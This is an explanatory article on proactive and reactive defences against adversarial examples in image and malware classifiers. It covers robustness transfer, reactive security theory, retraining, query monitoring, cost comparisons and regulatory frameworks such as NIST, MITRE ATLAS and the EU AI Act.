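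Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes together took twice the computation of ℓ2 training and raised the best average score only from 50.7 to 50.9. A method that uses no adversarial examples, and instead mixes random alterations of each training image, raised an ordinary network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its clean accuracy. Its score is well below that of adversarial training, but it takes far less computation.

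*MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. Against the worst-case attack, every model did worse than random guessing. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that robustness also carries over poorly from one perturbation budget to another. Training at a large budget reduces clean accuracy and robustness to small changes, while training at a small budget fails against stronger attacks.

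### Recent claims of transfer

Papers from 2025 and 2026 often report that a defence works against unseen attacks. An unseen attack may search in a new way among the kinds of input changes the designer expected, or it may use a kind of change the designer did not expect. Most of the evidence is about new ways of searching among expected changes.

Arce and colleagues say that training against a probability distribution of attacks can protect a network from entirely different ones. In one of their tests on MNIST, a second network generated the training attacks, so the designer did not have to specify any. The defended network kept 60% accuracy under projected gradient descent with 50 steps, compared with 6% for an undefended network and 14% for standard adversarial training. All attacks in the test had the same ℓ2 limit, so the result shows only that protection transfers between search methods.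 The comparison also favours the new method, because the standard adversarial training used a one-step attack, which often gives little protection against attacks with many steps.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) makes a similar claim for a detector. Trained on examples from the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, the detector was between 93.5% and 97.5% accurate on four other attacks. If half the test images were adversarial, as the figures suggest, it also wrongly flagged between 5% and 11% of clean images. These results provide little evidence about how it would perform against an attacker who targets the detector itself, because the four attacks targeted the classifier.

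*AMRM-Pure* (2026) describes an input cleaner tuned on ℓ∞ attacks that also works against attacks measured by other distances. On CIFAR-10, it kept 65.11% accuracy against ℓ1 changes and 73.57% against ℓ2 changes. These are good results, though a cleaner's measured robustness depends heavily on how the attacker computes the gradient. ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes are also still pixel changes, much closer to the ℓ∞ attacks it was tuned on than snow or rotation would be.

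The best evidence of transfer to a new kind of change comes from *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025). A CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ2 changes was 2.08% accurate when attacked by bending the image slightly, which moves pixels without altering their colours much. A second network, trained on the same ℓ2 changes with an added penalty, scored 48.23% against the same attack, which neither network had seen in training.

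The penalty is based on a theorem that bounds the difference between a network's losses under two attacks. The bound depends on how far each attack can move the network's raw class scores, plus a term that shrinks as the sample of images grows. Training therefore penalises that movement. If a clean image gets the scores 5, 2 and 0 and its altered version gets 4, 3 and 0, the distance between the two sets of scores is √2, or about 1.41, and the training loss rises by a multiple of that amount.

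The penalty lowered clean accuracy from 91.17% to 89.43% and doubled the training time. Its benefit also shrinks as the list of possible attacks grows. In a separate test with a smaller penalty, Dai and colleagues counted an image as correctly classified only if the network withstood all twelve attacks. The smaller penalty raised accuracy by this measure from 0.10% to 5.94%.

### A defender who learns from attacks

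Preparing in advance therefore covers only some of the attacks that may come. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) found that, under certain conditions, the loss a defender incurs by waiting for attacks and learning from them becomes negligible.

They consider a company's security manager with a fixed budget and represent the company's systems as an attack graph. Each point in the graph is a state the attacker can bring about, such as control of a web server, and each edge is a step from one state to another. An attack is a path through the graph from a fixed starting point.

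Reaching a point gives the attacker a reward. Using an edge has a cost, which is the budget the defender has put on that edge divided by its "attack surface", a number that is larger for edges that are harder to defend. Barth and colleagues compare this to building a wall across a hallway: the wider the hallway, the more bricks a wall of a given height needs. The defender wants to keep down the attacker's return:

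return on attack = total rewards / total costs

In one of their examples, a web server sits in front of a database. The web server has an attack surface of 9 and a reward of 1, the database has an attack surface of 1 and a reward of 9, and the defender's budget is 18. If the defender splits the budget equally, an attacker pays 9/9 = 1 to take the web server and gains 1. Going on to the database costs another 9/1 = 9 and gains 9. The attacker's return, gain divided by cost, is 1 whether they stop at the web server or go on to the database.

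If the defender spends the whole budget on the web server, the attacker pays 18/9 = 2 to attack both machines and gains 10, a return of 5. If the defender spends it all on the database, attacking the web server costs nothing and the return is unlimited. These calculations lead to an equal split, which security engineers call defence in depth.

A proactive defender in this model knows the whole graph and all the rewards, and chooses one allocation for good. A reactive defender knows nothing at first and sees an edge only after an attacker has used it. The attacker knows the defender's current allocation before choosing each attack. The reactive defender follows these steps:

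1. Spend nothing until the first attack.
2. After each attack, add any newly revealed edges to the list of known ones.
3. For each known edge, count the attacks that have used it and divide by its attack surface. Call the result c.
4. Give the edge a weight of (1/β)ᶜ, where β is a number between 0 and 1.
5. Divide the budget among the known edges in proportion to their weights.

The rule never uses the rewards. If an edge leads to something valuable, attackers will keep using it and its share of the budget will grow. β controls how quickly this happens. When β is close to 0, the defender moves almost the whole budget to the edges used in the last attack, and when it is close to 1, the allocation hardly changes. Barth and colleagues let β rise towards 1 over time, so that the defender adapts quickly at first and more slowly later.

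### Two edges and a budget of one

The smallest interesting case has two edges that lead from the start to the same target. Each edge has an attack surface of 1, the target has a reward of 1, and the budget is 1. The table shows the defender over five attacks. To keep the arithmetic simple, β is fixed at 0.5, so each attack doubles the weight of the edge it uses.

| Attack | Budget on edge A | Budget on edge B | Edge attacked | Attacker's cost |
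|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | B | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | A | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | A | 0.80 |

The attacker has gained 5 and paid 1.97, a return of 2.5. The best fixed defence would have put the whole budget on edge A from the beginning. The attacker would then have paid 4, for a return of 1.25, so the reactive defender has done half as well. But most of the difference comes from the first two attacks, which cost the attacker nothing. If the attacker keeps using edge A for a total of 100 attacks, they pay 96.7 against the reactive defence and 99 against the fixed one, and the returns differ by about 2%.

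An attacker who knows the rule would not keep using the best-defended edge. Barth and colleagues use the same graph to study a harder opponent, who picks an edge at random each time, so past attacks do not help predict the next one. A reactive defender who spends the whole budget imposes an average cost of 0.5 per attack on this attacker, or 50 over 100 attacks. By chance, one edge will be attacked more often, typically about 54 times, and a defender who knew in advance which one could impose a cost of 54. The gap is 8%, and it falls to about 0.8% after 10,000 attacks.

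The main theorem holds for every graph and every sequence of attacks. For any small positive α, the attacker's return against the reactive defender is, after enough attacks, at most 1 + α times the return against the best fixed defence. In the two-edge case with α = 0.1, about 28,000 attacks are enough by Barth and colleagues' formula. This number grows roughly with the square of 1/α, and the random-attacker example shows that no reactive rule can avoid growth of that kind.

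Barth and colleagues name two conditions for reactive defence. No single attack can be catastrophic, because the defender must survive early attacks to learn from them. The budget must also be liquid, meaning the defender can move it from one edge to another without penalty, as when a manager reassigns staff from firewalls to databases.

Under these conditions, a reactive defender can even do better than a proactive one who has guessed wrongly. Suppose only one of ten equally exposed targets is valuable, and the defender does not know which. A proactive defender has little choice but to spread the budget evenly, which gives the attacker ten times the return they would get against a defender who knew. A reactive defender learns from the attacks which target is valuable. Barth and colleagues therefore advise managers to invest in monitoring and in the ability to change course quickly, and to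 weigh all past attacks instead of overreacting to the latest.

### How well the model fits a neural network

One could apply the theorem to a classifier by treating each kind of alteration, such as pixel noise, rotation or recolouring, as an edge, and the computation available for training as the budget. The analogy is reasonable for a spam filter, because attacks are frequent, one spam email that gets through does little damage, and the operator can move effort from one trick to another within days. The proof depends on assumptions that fit other systems less well.

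In the model, the defender sees every attack as soon as it is over, but the owner of a real classifier often does not notice a successful attack because the system has accepted the adversarial example as ordinary. Users report spam that reaches their inboxes, but an altered photograph that gets past an automatic check may go unreported.

The model also assumes that the cost of an attack rises in proportion to defence spending. Barth and colleagues defend this as a manager's view, in which many small repairs together raise the cost smoothly, but accept that a step would describe a single repair better. The robustness of neural networks has often changed in steps. Defensive distillation seemed to stop nearly every attack, but was almost worthless once Carlini and Wagner found a simple way round it. An attacker who has found such a method can reuse it with no further effort.

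Whether the budget can easily be moved between defences depends on how quickly a network can learn a new defence without losing an old one. The retraining experiments below suggest that switching carries a penalty, but that designers can reduce it.

Some uses do not meet the first condition, because a single success is enough for the attacker. A driverless car that misreads a stop sign, for example, may not get a second chance. Barth and colleagues say that reactive approaches do not suit such cases.

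The theorem also guarantees only that a learning defender will nearly match the best fixed division of the same budget, and that division may itself perform poorly. If no available defence withstands the worst attack, as in the *MultiRobustBench* results, the reactive defender can match the best of them and still fail against that attack.

### Retraining on new attacks

Dai and colleagues studied the situation that Barth and colleagues describe in general terms, in which a company deploys a robust network and then learns of a new attack. Dai and colleagues require the network to do well against every attack known for longer than a grace period, and to offer at least some protection against newer ones. Retraining from scratch after every discovery would meet the first requirement but takes a long time. They instead fine-tune the deployed network, which means continuing to train it for a short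 while on new examples.

They introduced attacks one at a time. The table shows two networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the two earliest attacks over the first three stages. Each update trains only on the newest attack.

| Stage | No penalty: ℓ2 changes | No penalty: bending | With penalty: ℓ2 changes | With penalty: bending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ℓ2 changes | 69.70% | 2.08% | 69.84% | 48.23% |
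| Updated for bending | 45.45% | 54.50% | 62.22% | 61.50% |
| Updated for ℓ∞ changes | 70.53% | 11.17% | 69.15% | 47.33% |

Without the penalty, each update undid part of the previous one. Training the network against bending lowered its accuracy against ℓ2 changes by 24 points, and then training it against ℓ∞ changes lowered its accuracy against bending by 43 points. This is the overreaction that Barth and colleagues warn against, and the penalty reduced it considerably.

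Replaying old attacks helps further. In one version, each batch of training images uses a single attack, chosen with probability proportional to the network's recent error on it. If the error is 60% on one attack and 20% on another, the first is used for three batches out of four on average. Like the rule of Barth and colleagues, this directs effort to where the defence is failing, but it measures failure during training instead of by watching attackers.

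With replay and the penalty, the network reached 34.92% accuracy when the attacker could choose the most effective of four attacks for each image. Training from scratch on all four gave 37.44%. Fine-tuning took about three hours per new attack, or 27 hours in total including the initial training. Training once from scratch with the most thorough method took 61 hours, and a company that retrained from scratch after every discovery would spend much of that time again. On the two other datasets in the study, however, training from scratch gave better results, and Dai and colleagues leave open which approach is best.

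A network may need updating even when nobody is attacking the classifier itself. Malware changes constantly, so a detector trained on last year's programs slowly becomes less accurate, a problem called concept drift. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) simulates a Windows malware detector that its owner updates every month. In its data, between 27% and 50% of the malware families in any month had not appeared the month before. Each update used a fixed set of older programs and 500 newly labelled ones, and the detector was tested on the following month's malware. With fewer than 500 labels, it was unusable at low false-alarm rates. Labelling requires taking programs apart or running them in isolation, which limits how fast an owner can react.

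Monthly updates kept the detector current but did not make it robust. In a white-box attack, Li and colleagues applied projected gradient descent to the image the detector makes from each program, and succeeded every time. In a black-box attack, they used the detector's confidence score to guide changes to the program itself that preserved what it does, and succeeded 13% of the time.

They then added adversarial examples to the monthly training. Using rewritten versions of the newest malware cut the rewriting attack's success rate from 13% to about 5%, and the detector still caught nearly as much unaltered malware. Each update took 0.76 hours instead of 0.24. Rewriting the older programs as well lowered the attack's success rate only to about 3%. It also increased the time per update to 18.4 hours and reduced the share of unaltered malware that the detector caught by 32 to 44 percentage points.

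Training on one attack mostly did not protect detectors against the other. Detectors trained on rewritten programs failed every time against projected gradient descent. At most settings, detectors trained on projected gradient descent did no better against rewriting than the undefended detector. Protection against projected gradient descent also depended on the attack budget used in training. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, an attack with a budget of 8 succeeded 70% of the time on average against detectors trained at a budget of 2, and 9% of the time against detectors trained at 8.

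These updates mix both cycles. They learn from past attacks through new malware from a public feed of real samples, and they simulate attacks through versions that Li and colleagues rewrote. An owner can run both cycles side by side, and the results suggest that the simulated attack has to resemble the one that eventually arrives.

Drift and attacks are hard to tell apart. If the detector's confidence drops, or more inputs differ from the training data, someone may be probing the system, or people may only have started using new software. An owner who retrains on all incoming data does not need to distinguish the two, but does need correct labels, because training on a mislabelled adversarial example would reinforce the error the attacker wanted.

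One version of Arce and colleagues' reactive defence learns from the suspicious input itself. It averages over the plausible parameter settings, giving more influence to those that make the input more probable. On MNIST this version scored 81% under projected gradient descent, and the version that averages equally scored 77%, a difference within the spread between test sets. The defence starts over with each input, so it does not accumulate experience in the way Barth and colleagues have in mind.

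### Watching for the search

A black-box attacker usually has to try many variants of an input before one works, and those attempts can reveal the attack. The rewriting attack on the malware detector searches in six rounds of 40 trials, so it may submit up to 240 versions of one program, each at most 5% larger than the original. Each file looks unremarkable on its own, but an operator who looks at the sequence sees somebody repeatedly submitting nearly the same file while its malware score falls.

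A monitor for such searches stores a compact fingerprint of each recent input and compares every new input with the stored ones. When too many lie close together, it blocks the client or passes the case to a person, without changing the classifier. It can therefore stop an attack before it succeeds, and it gives the operator the information that Barth and colleagues assume is available in their model.

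An attacker who knows the rule can evade it in several ways. If the monitor raises an alarm at 50 similar inputs from one account, five accounts that send 48 each can complete the search unnoticed. Comparing inputs across all accounts prevents this but requires a much larger memory. If a service receives a million inputs a day and stores the last 100,000, its memory covers about two and a half hours. The attacker can send 49 variants in each such period and finish the search in about twelve hours. Attackers may also disguise each query, for instance by shifting an image slightly, so that the fingerprints no longer match.

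The operator can make the search harder by returning only a label, since the rewriting attack depends on a confidence score. However, other attacks need only the label, and Tramèr and Boneh used several of them to uncover the masked gradients on MNIST.

Monitoring also does nothing against an attacker who uses the network's parameters, or a good enough substitute network, to find an adversarial example offline and then submits it once. Legitimate users sometimes send long runs of similar inputs, such as successive frames from a camera or successive builds of the same program, so a strict threshold would block them too. A useful test of a monitor should report how many ordinary clients it blocks, and how many queries, accounts and hours an attacker needs once the attacker knows how the monitor works.

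## How practitioners use the distinction

Adversarial training requires someone who can retrain the network, while a detector or query monitor requires someone to deal with its alarms. In many organisations these are different people with different budgets. The best practical reason for sorting defences into proactive and reactive ones is therefore to separate work for a development plan from work that adds to running costs.

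The distinction also narrows the options for owners who cannot change the network, refuse an input or wait long for an answer. A team that has spent its training budget can only add a defence that works at run time. Customers and regulators who want evidence before launch can ask for tests of a hardened network or for a robustness certificate. A detector's false-alarm rate on real inputs, however, becomes clear only once the system is in use.

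### The labels in applied research

In *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security* (2019), a study of network intrusion detection, Clements and colleagues follow Yuan and colleagues in calling distillation and adversarial training proactive and PixelDefend reactive. In their experiments they attack an intrusion detector called Kitsune and test no defences.

Kitsune runs on network switches. It describes the traffic with about 100 statistics and raises an alarm when its autoencoders reproduce them badly, much as MagNet does with images. Clements and colleagues ran four attacks on 1,000 samples of ordinary traffic, and all four changed Kitsune's verdict every time. One of them altered only 1.21 of the 100 statistics on average. (The attacks changed the statistics directly, so a real attacker would still have to produce traffic that matched them.)

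Distillation and standard adversarial training are both proactive defences, but neither can be applied to Kitsune without changes, and a network engineer could not tell this from the label "proactive". Distillation needs class probabilities, but Kitsune produces a single score for how unusual the traffic is. Standard adversarial training needs correctly labelled inputs, but Kitsune learns only from traffic assumed to be harmless.

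Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Dynamic Risk Assessment*, compare three defences for a network that classifies breast-cancer images. The first retrains the network on adversarial examples. The second removes noise by passing data through all or part of an autoencoder. The third, which they call prediction similarity, monitors queries by comparing each image with earlier ones.

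| Defence | Label in the paper | Existing adversarial examples corrected | Result against new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on adversarial examples | Reactive | 92.0% | New examples were easy to find |
| Autoencoder before the network | Proactive | 70.5% | Changes became visible to people |
| Encoder inside the network, with the last part retrained | Proactive | 64.3% | Changes became visible to people |
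| Autoencoder inside the network | Proactive | 60.4% | Changes became visible to people |
| Prediction similarity | Proactive | None | Detected 99.5% of attempts |

They quote the same definitions as Clements and colleagues, yet they call adversarial training reactive and a detector proactive. They may have been thinking about timing, since their retraining starts from existing adversarial examples, while the detector can flag an attack before the attacker has found a working example.

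Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is "not helpful", but they retrained on a fixed set of adversarial examples, whereas Mądry and colleagues generate new ones for every batch. The 99.5% figure is reported without a false-alarm rate and, as with any query monitor, does not cover attacks prepared offline.

When their detector raises an alarm, it also returns a different class, to make the attacker believe the attack has worked. This could be dangerous in a hospital, where several images from one patient may look alike and trigger a false alarm that replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. The same alarm would do much less harm as an input to risk assessment, which is the use they propose.

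### Layers of defence

*Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys defences for semantic communication systems, in which one neural network sends a compressed version of a message's meaning and another reconstructs it. An attacker can change the meaning that arrives without causing transmission errors, so the usual checks for damaged data don't detect the attack.

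Practitioners sort defences into preventive, reactive and certifiable ones. Preventive defences act before deployment and depend on how well the designer predicted the attack. Reactive defences monitor or transform inputs while the system runs, add delay, and often fail against attackers who know about them. Certifiable defences give proofs of robustness but are hard to scale and may cover only some inputs. With this third category, practitioners don't have to decide whether randomised smoothing is proactive or reactive.

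Zhang, Liang and colleagues argue that these systems need all three. Hardening reduces the number of failures, run-time checks catch some of those that remain, and certified components protect the parts where failure is unacceptable. They then regroup the defences by whether they act in the encoder and decoder, on the wireless channel, in the shared knowledge that both ends rely on, or across the network. Engineers can use this grouping directly because each place faces its own kind of attack. Hardening the decoder, for example, does not help if someone has tampered with the shared knowledge.

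How much a second layer adds depends on whether the layers fail on the same inputs. Suppose a hardened network mislabels 30% of attacked inputs and a detector misses 20%. If the failures are independent, 6% of attacks get past both. But an attacker who knows about both layers will search for inputs that fool them together, which could raise the share to 20%. It could go higher if the detector's 20% miss rate was measured without attacks on the detector itself.

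Earlier results on combining the two kinds of defence are mixed. Athalye and colleagues found that PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained network, but Yun and colleagues' detector did far better with a hardened classifier than with an ordinary one. Using several detectors can also raise the false alarm rate, since two that each flag 5% of clean inputs can together flag up to 10%.

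Layered defences are most justified when each layer stops a different kind of attacker. Hardening works against someone who prepares an image offline, a query monitor against someone who searches through the public interface, and access controls against someone who wants to steal the parameters. Combining two detectors that look for the same kind of irregularity is much less likely to help.

### What each defence costs

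Adversarial training multiplies the computation needed for training. With a K-step attack, it takes K gradient computations to alter each batch and one more to update the parameters. One step therefore doubles the computation, and the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used increase it eightfold.

Run-time defences add little or no computation to training but require extra computation for every input. Which kind of defence uses less computation overall depends on how many inputs the system will handle.

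Suppose ordinary training goes through 50,000 images 200 times, which takes 10 million gradient computations. Seven-step adversarial training takes 80 million. A gradient computation takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes through the network, so the extra 70 million are equivalent to about 210 million passes. The table shows how many inputs each run-time defence can process before its extra computation exceeds that amount.

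| Defence | Extra passes per input | Inputs until it costs more than the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing with three simplified versions | 3 | 70 million |
| Dropout uncertainty | 50 | 4.2 million |
| Randomised smoothing, 100 noisy copies | 99 | 2.1 million |
| Diffusion purification, about 100 steps | About 100, through a separate network | About 2.1 million, if that network is as large as the classifier |
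| Randomised smoothing, 100,000 noisy copies | 99,999 | 2,100 |

A website that checks a million images a day would reach 70 million in ten weeks, so adversarial training soon becomes the cheaper choice for it. A hospital that classifies 200 images a day would take more than 900 years to reach that number.

Defences also differ in how much delay they add. A system with enough hardware can process the noisy copies for randomised smoothing in parallel, but a diffusion purifier has to run its steps one after another. If each step takes 10 milliseconds, 100 steps take a second. With a camera that produces ten images a second, the purifier would fall further behind with every image.

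Zhang, Liang and colleagues say that preventive defences add no run-time overhead, but this is true only if the hardened network is no larger than the one it replaces. Mądry and colleagues made their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider, and the computation in most of its layers grows roughly with the square of the width. Each input therefore takes about a hundred times as much computation, far more than feature squeezing would add. The label "preventive" indicates when the defender builds the defence, but not whether most of the computation happens then or at run time.

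### What official documents use instead

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of a reference work on attacks and defences published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and it lists defences under the attacks they address. The part on adversarial examples does not divide defences into proactive and reactive ones.

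Vassilev and colleagues name adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as three classes of defence that have proved resilient. Their list includes no detectors or input cleaners. They warn that all three classes trade accuracy for robustness and need more computation. They do not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application.

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The mitigations it lists include model hardening, input restoration, adversarial input detection and limits on the number of queries. ATLAS also links mitigations to stages of a system's life, such as building the model or monitoring it in use. This grouping is close to the common distinction between proactive and reactive defences, though ATLAS does not use those words.

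Of the three, only the EU's AI Act lists prevention, detection and response as separate tasks. Article 15(5), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires safeguards for high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks". Its list of attacks explicitly includes adversarial examples.

| Document | How it sorts defences | Separates prevention, detection and response? |
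|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | By the attack they address, then by method | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | By individual measure, linked to stages of the system's life | Partly, through the stages |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | By task | Yes |

The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate level" of robustness without specifying how much is enough, and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks. Article 15(5) refers to "unauthorised third parties", so it is arguable whether it covers an attacker who is a legitimate user of the system, such as a customer who uploads an altered photograph.

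Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet, because in July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* that the technical standards companies would need to show compliance were not ready.

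A system on the market before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### What organisations say they do

There is little evidence on which defences organisations use. Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers about why defences were missing. They found little institutional support or training, difficulty in judging the risk, and company goals that favoured other work.

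Both samples are small, and neither study measures how many organisations harden their networks and how many use detectors. The studies do suggest that at many companies, someone has to argue that the threat deserves a budget before the company can choose between the two.

Reported attacks give some idea of what defences face. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. The detector sends uncertain cases to security analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such cases. The attackers had used only simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images, without gradients or any other optimisation.

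They also cite the identity-checking service ID.me, which found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of someone else. Hardening a network only against tiny pixel changes would not have prepared it for most of these attempts.

### Whether the label helps with planning

The main criticism of the reactive/proactive distinction is that it predicts neither how robust a defence is nor how much compute it needs. Adversarial training and distillation are both proactive, but only adversarial training has stayed robust against later attacks. Feature squeezing and diffusion purification are both reactive, running at inference and leaving the classifier unchanged, but feature squeezing adds three forward passes while diffusion purification adds about a hundred.

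Supporters of the reactive/proactive label can reply that it helps with planning, even if it doesn't show how well a defence works. A project manager who reads "proactive" knows that the decision has to come before training, and that deciding later may mean training the network again.

The reply is fair, but it assumes that everyone uses the same definition. A manager who used the labels from Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues would assign adversarial training to the operations team and budget for the detector under development. "Training-time" and "run-time" serve the same purpose in a plan with less risk of confusion. Neither pair of terms helps much in choosing between two products.

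### A hospital buys an image classifier

Suppose a hospital buys a classifier that marks images of tissue as suspicious or clear. The supplier keeps the parameters secret, and the hospital processes 200 images a day.

If the hospital starts from the distinction between reactive and proactive defences, it will conclude that it needs a reactive one because it cannot retrain the network. Its options are then detectors, input cleaning and query monitors. Most detectors need access to the classifier, which the hospital may not have, but it could train an autoencoder like MagNet's on its own ordinary images. It could also clean every image, but this might remove the few abnormal cells that matter. The hospital would probably choose the autoencoder without having considered who would attack the system.

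Starting from the threat model leads to different defences. If all the images come from the hospital's own scanners, an attacker has to break into the hospital's systems or already work there. Someone with that access may be able to swap the whole image or edit the report, and no defence of the classifier would detect this. The hospital would do better to restrict access and have the scanner add a digital signature to each image, so that even small later changes can be detected. Neither measure appears in the usual lists of proactive and reactive defences.

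If other clinics or patients send in images, the sender controls the input, and a signature from the hospital's scanner does not help. The attacker also does not need the supplier's parameters. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) consider attacks built on a substitute network the most realistic threat to a secret model, because the attacker needs to submit only one image.

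One study tested nine substitute-model attacks on 181 image classifiers. The attacks worked best when the substitute and target were both hardened or both ordinary. On CIFAR-10, a matching substitute lowered an ordinary target's accuracy by about 49 percentage points more than a mismatched one did. For a hardened target, the difference was only about 5 points. Keeping quiet about whether a product is hardened therefore protects a hospital using it mainly if the product is not hardened, and a sales brochure may reveal whether it is.

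This hospital can easily refuse to classify flagged images, because its pathologists can read them instead. If a detector flags 5% of clean images, the pathologists have about ten extra images to read a day, which takes 50 minutes at five minutes each. Attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm will be false. The detector is most useful if the hospital lets the classifier clear images that no person will see. If a pathologist reads every image anyway, the classifier's mistakes matter less and the detector may not be worth buying.

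The supplier controls the model, so the hospital can use the contract to ask for hardening. It can request clean accuracy on its own images, robust accuracy at a stated perturbation budget, and a test by outsiders who know the defences. A good accuracy score does not show that a model is robust. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked the image input of two open models, and the one that was less accurate on clean images lost less accuracy under attack.

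The hospital should also consider how much accuracy it would lose by hardening its network. On ImageNet, the ordinary networks in Fenaux and colleagues' collection averaged 75.78% clean accuracy and the hardened ones 71.66%. The two groups contain different architectures, so the gap is only a rough guide. If the same gap held for tissue images, the hospital would get about eight more wrong labels a day, whether or not anyone attacked the network. For images from its own scanners, hardening is not worth that loss. For images from outside, the decision depends on how likely fraud is and whether a person checks the result.

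A classifier of this kind will normally count as a medical device, so Article 15 would apply only from August 2028. It would not cover a product already on sale unless the product's design changes significantly or it is intended for public authorities. Until Article 15 applies, a hospital in the EU can rely only on the terms of its contract and on any safeguards that medical-device law already requires.
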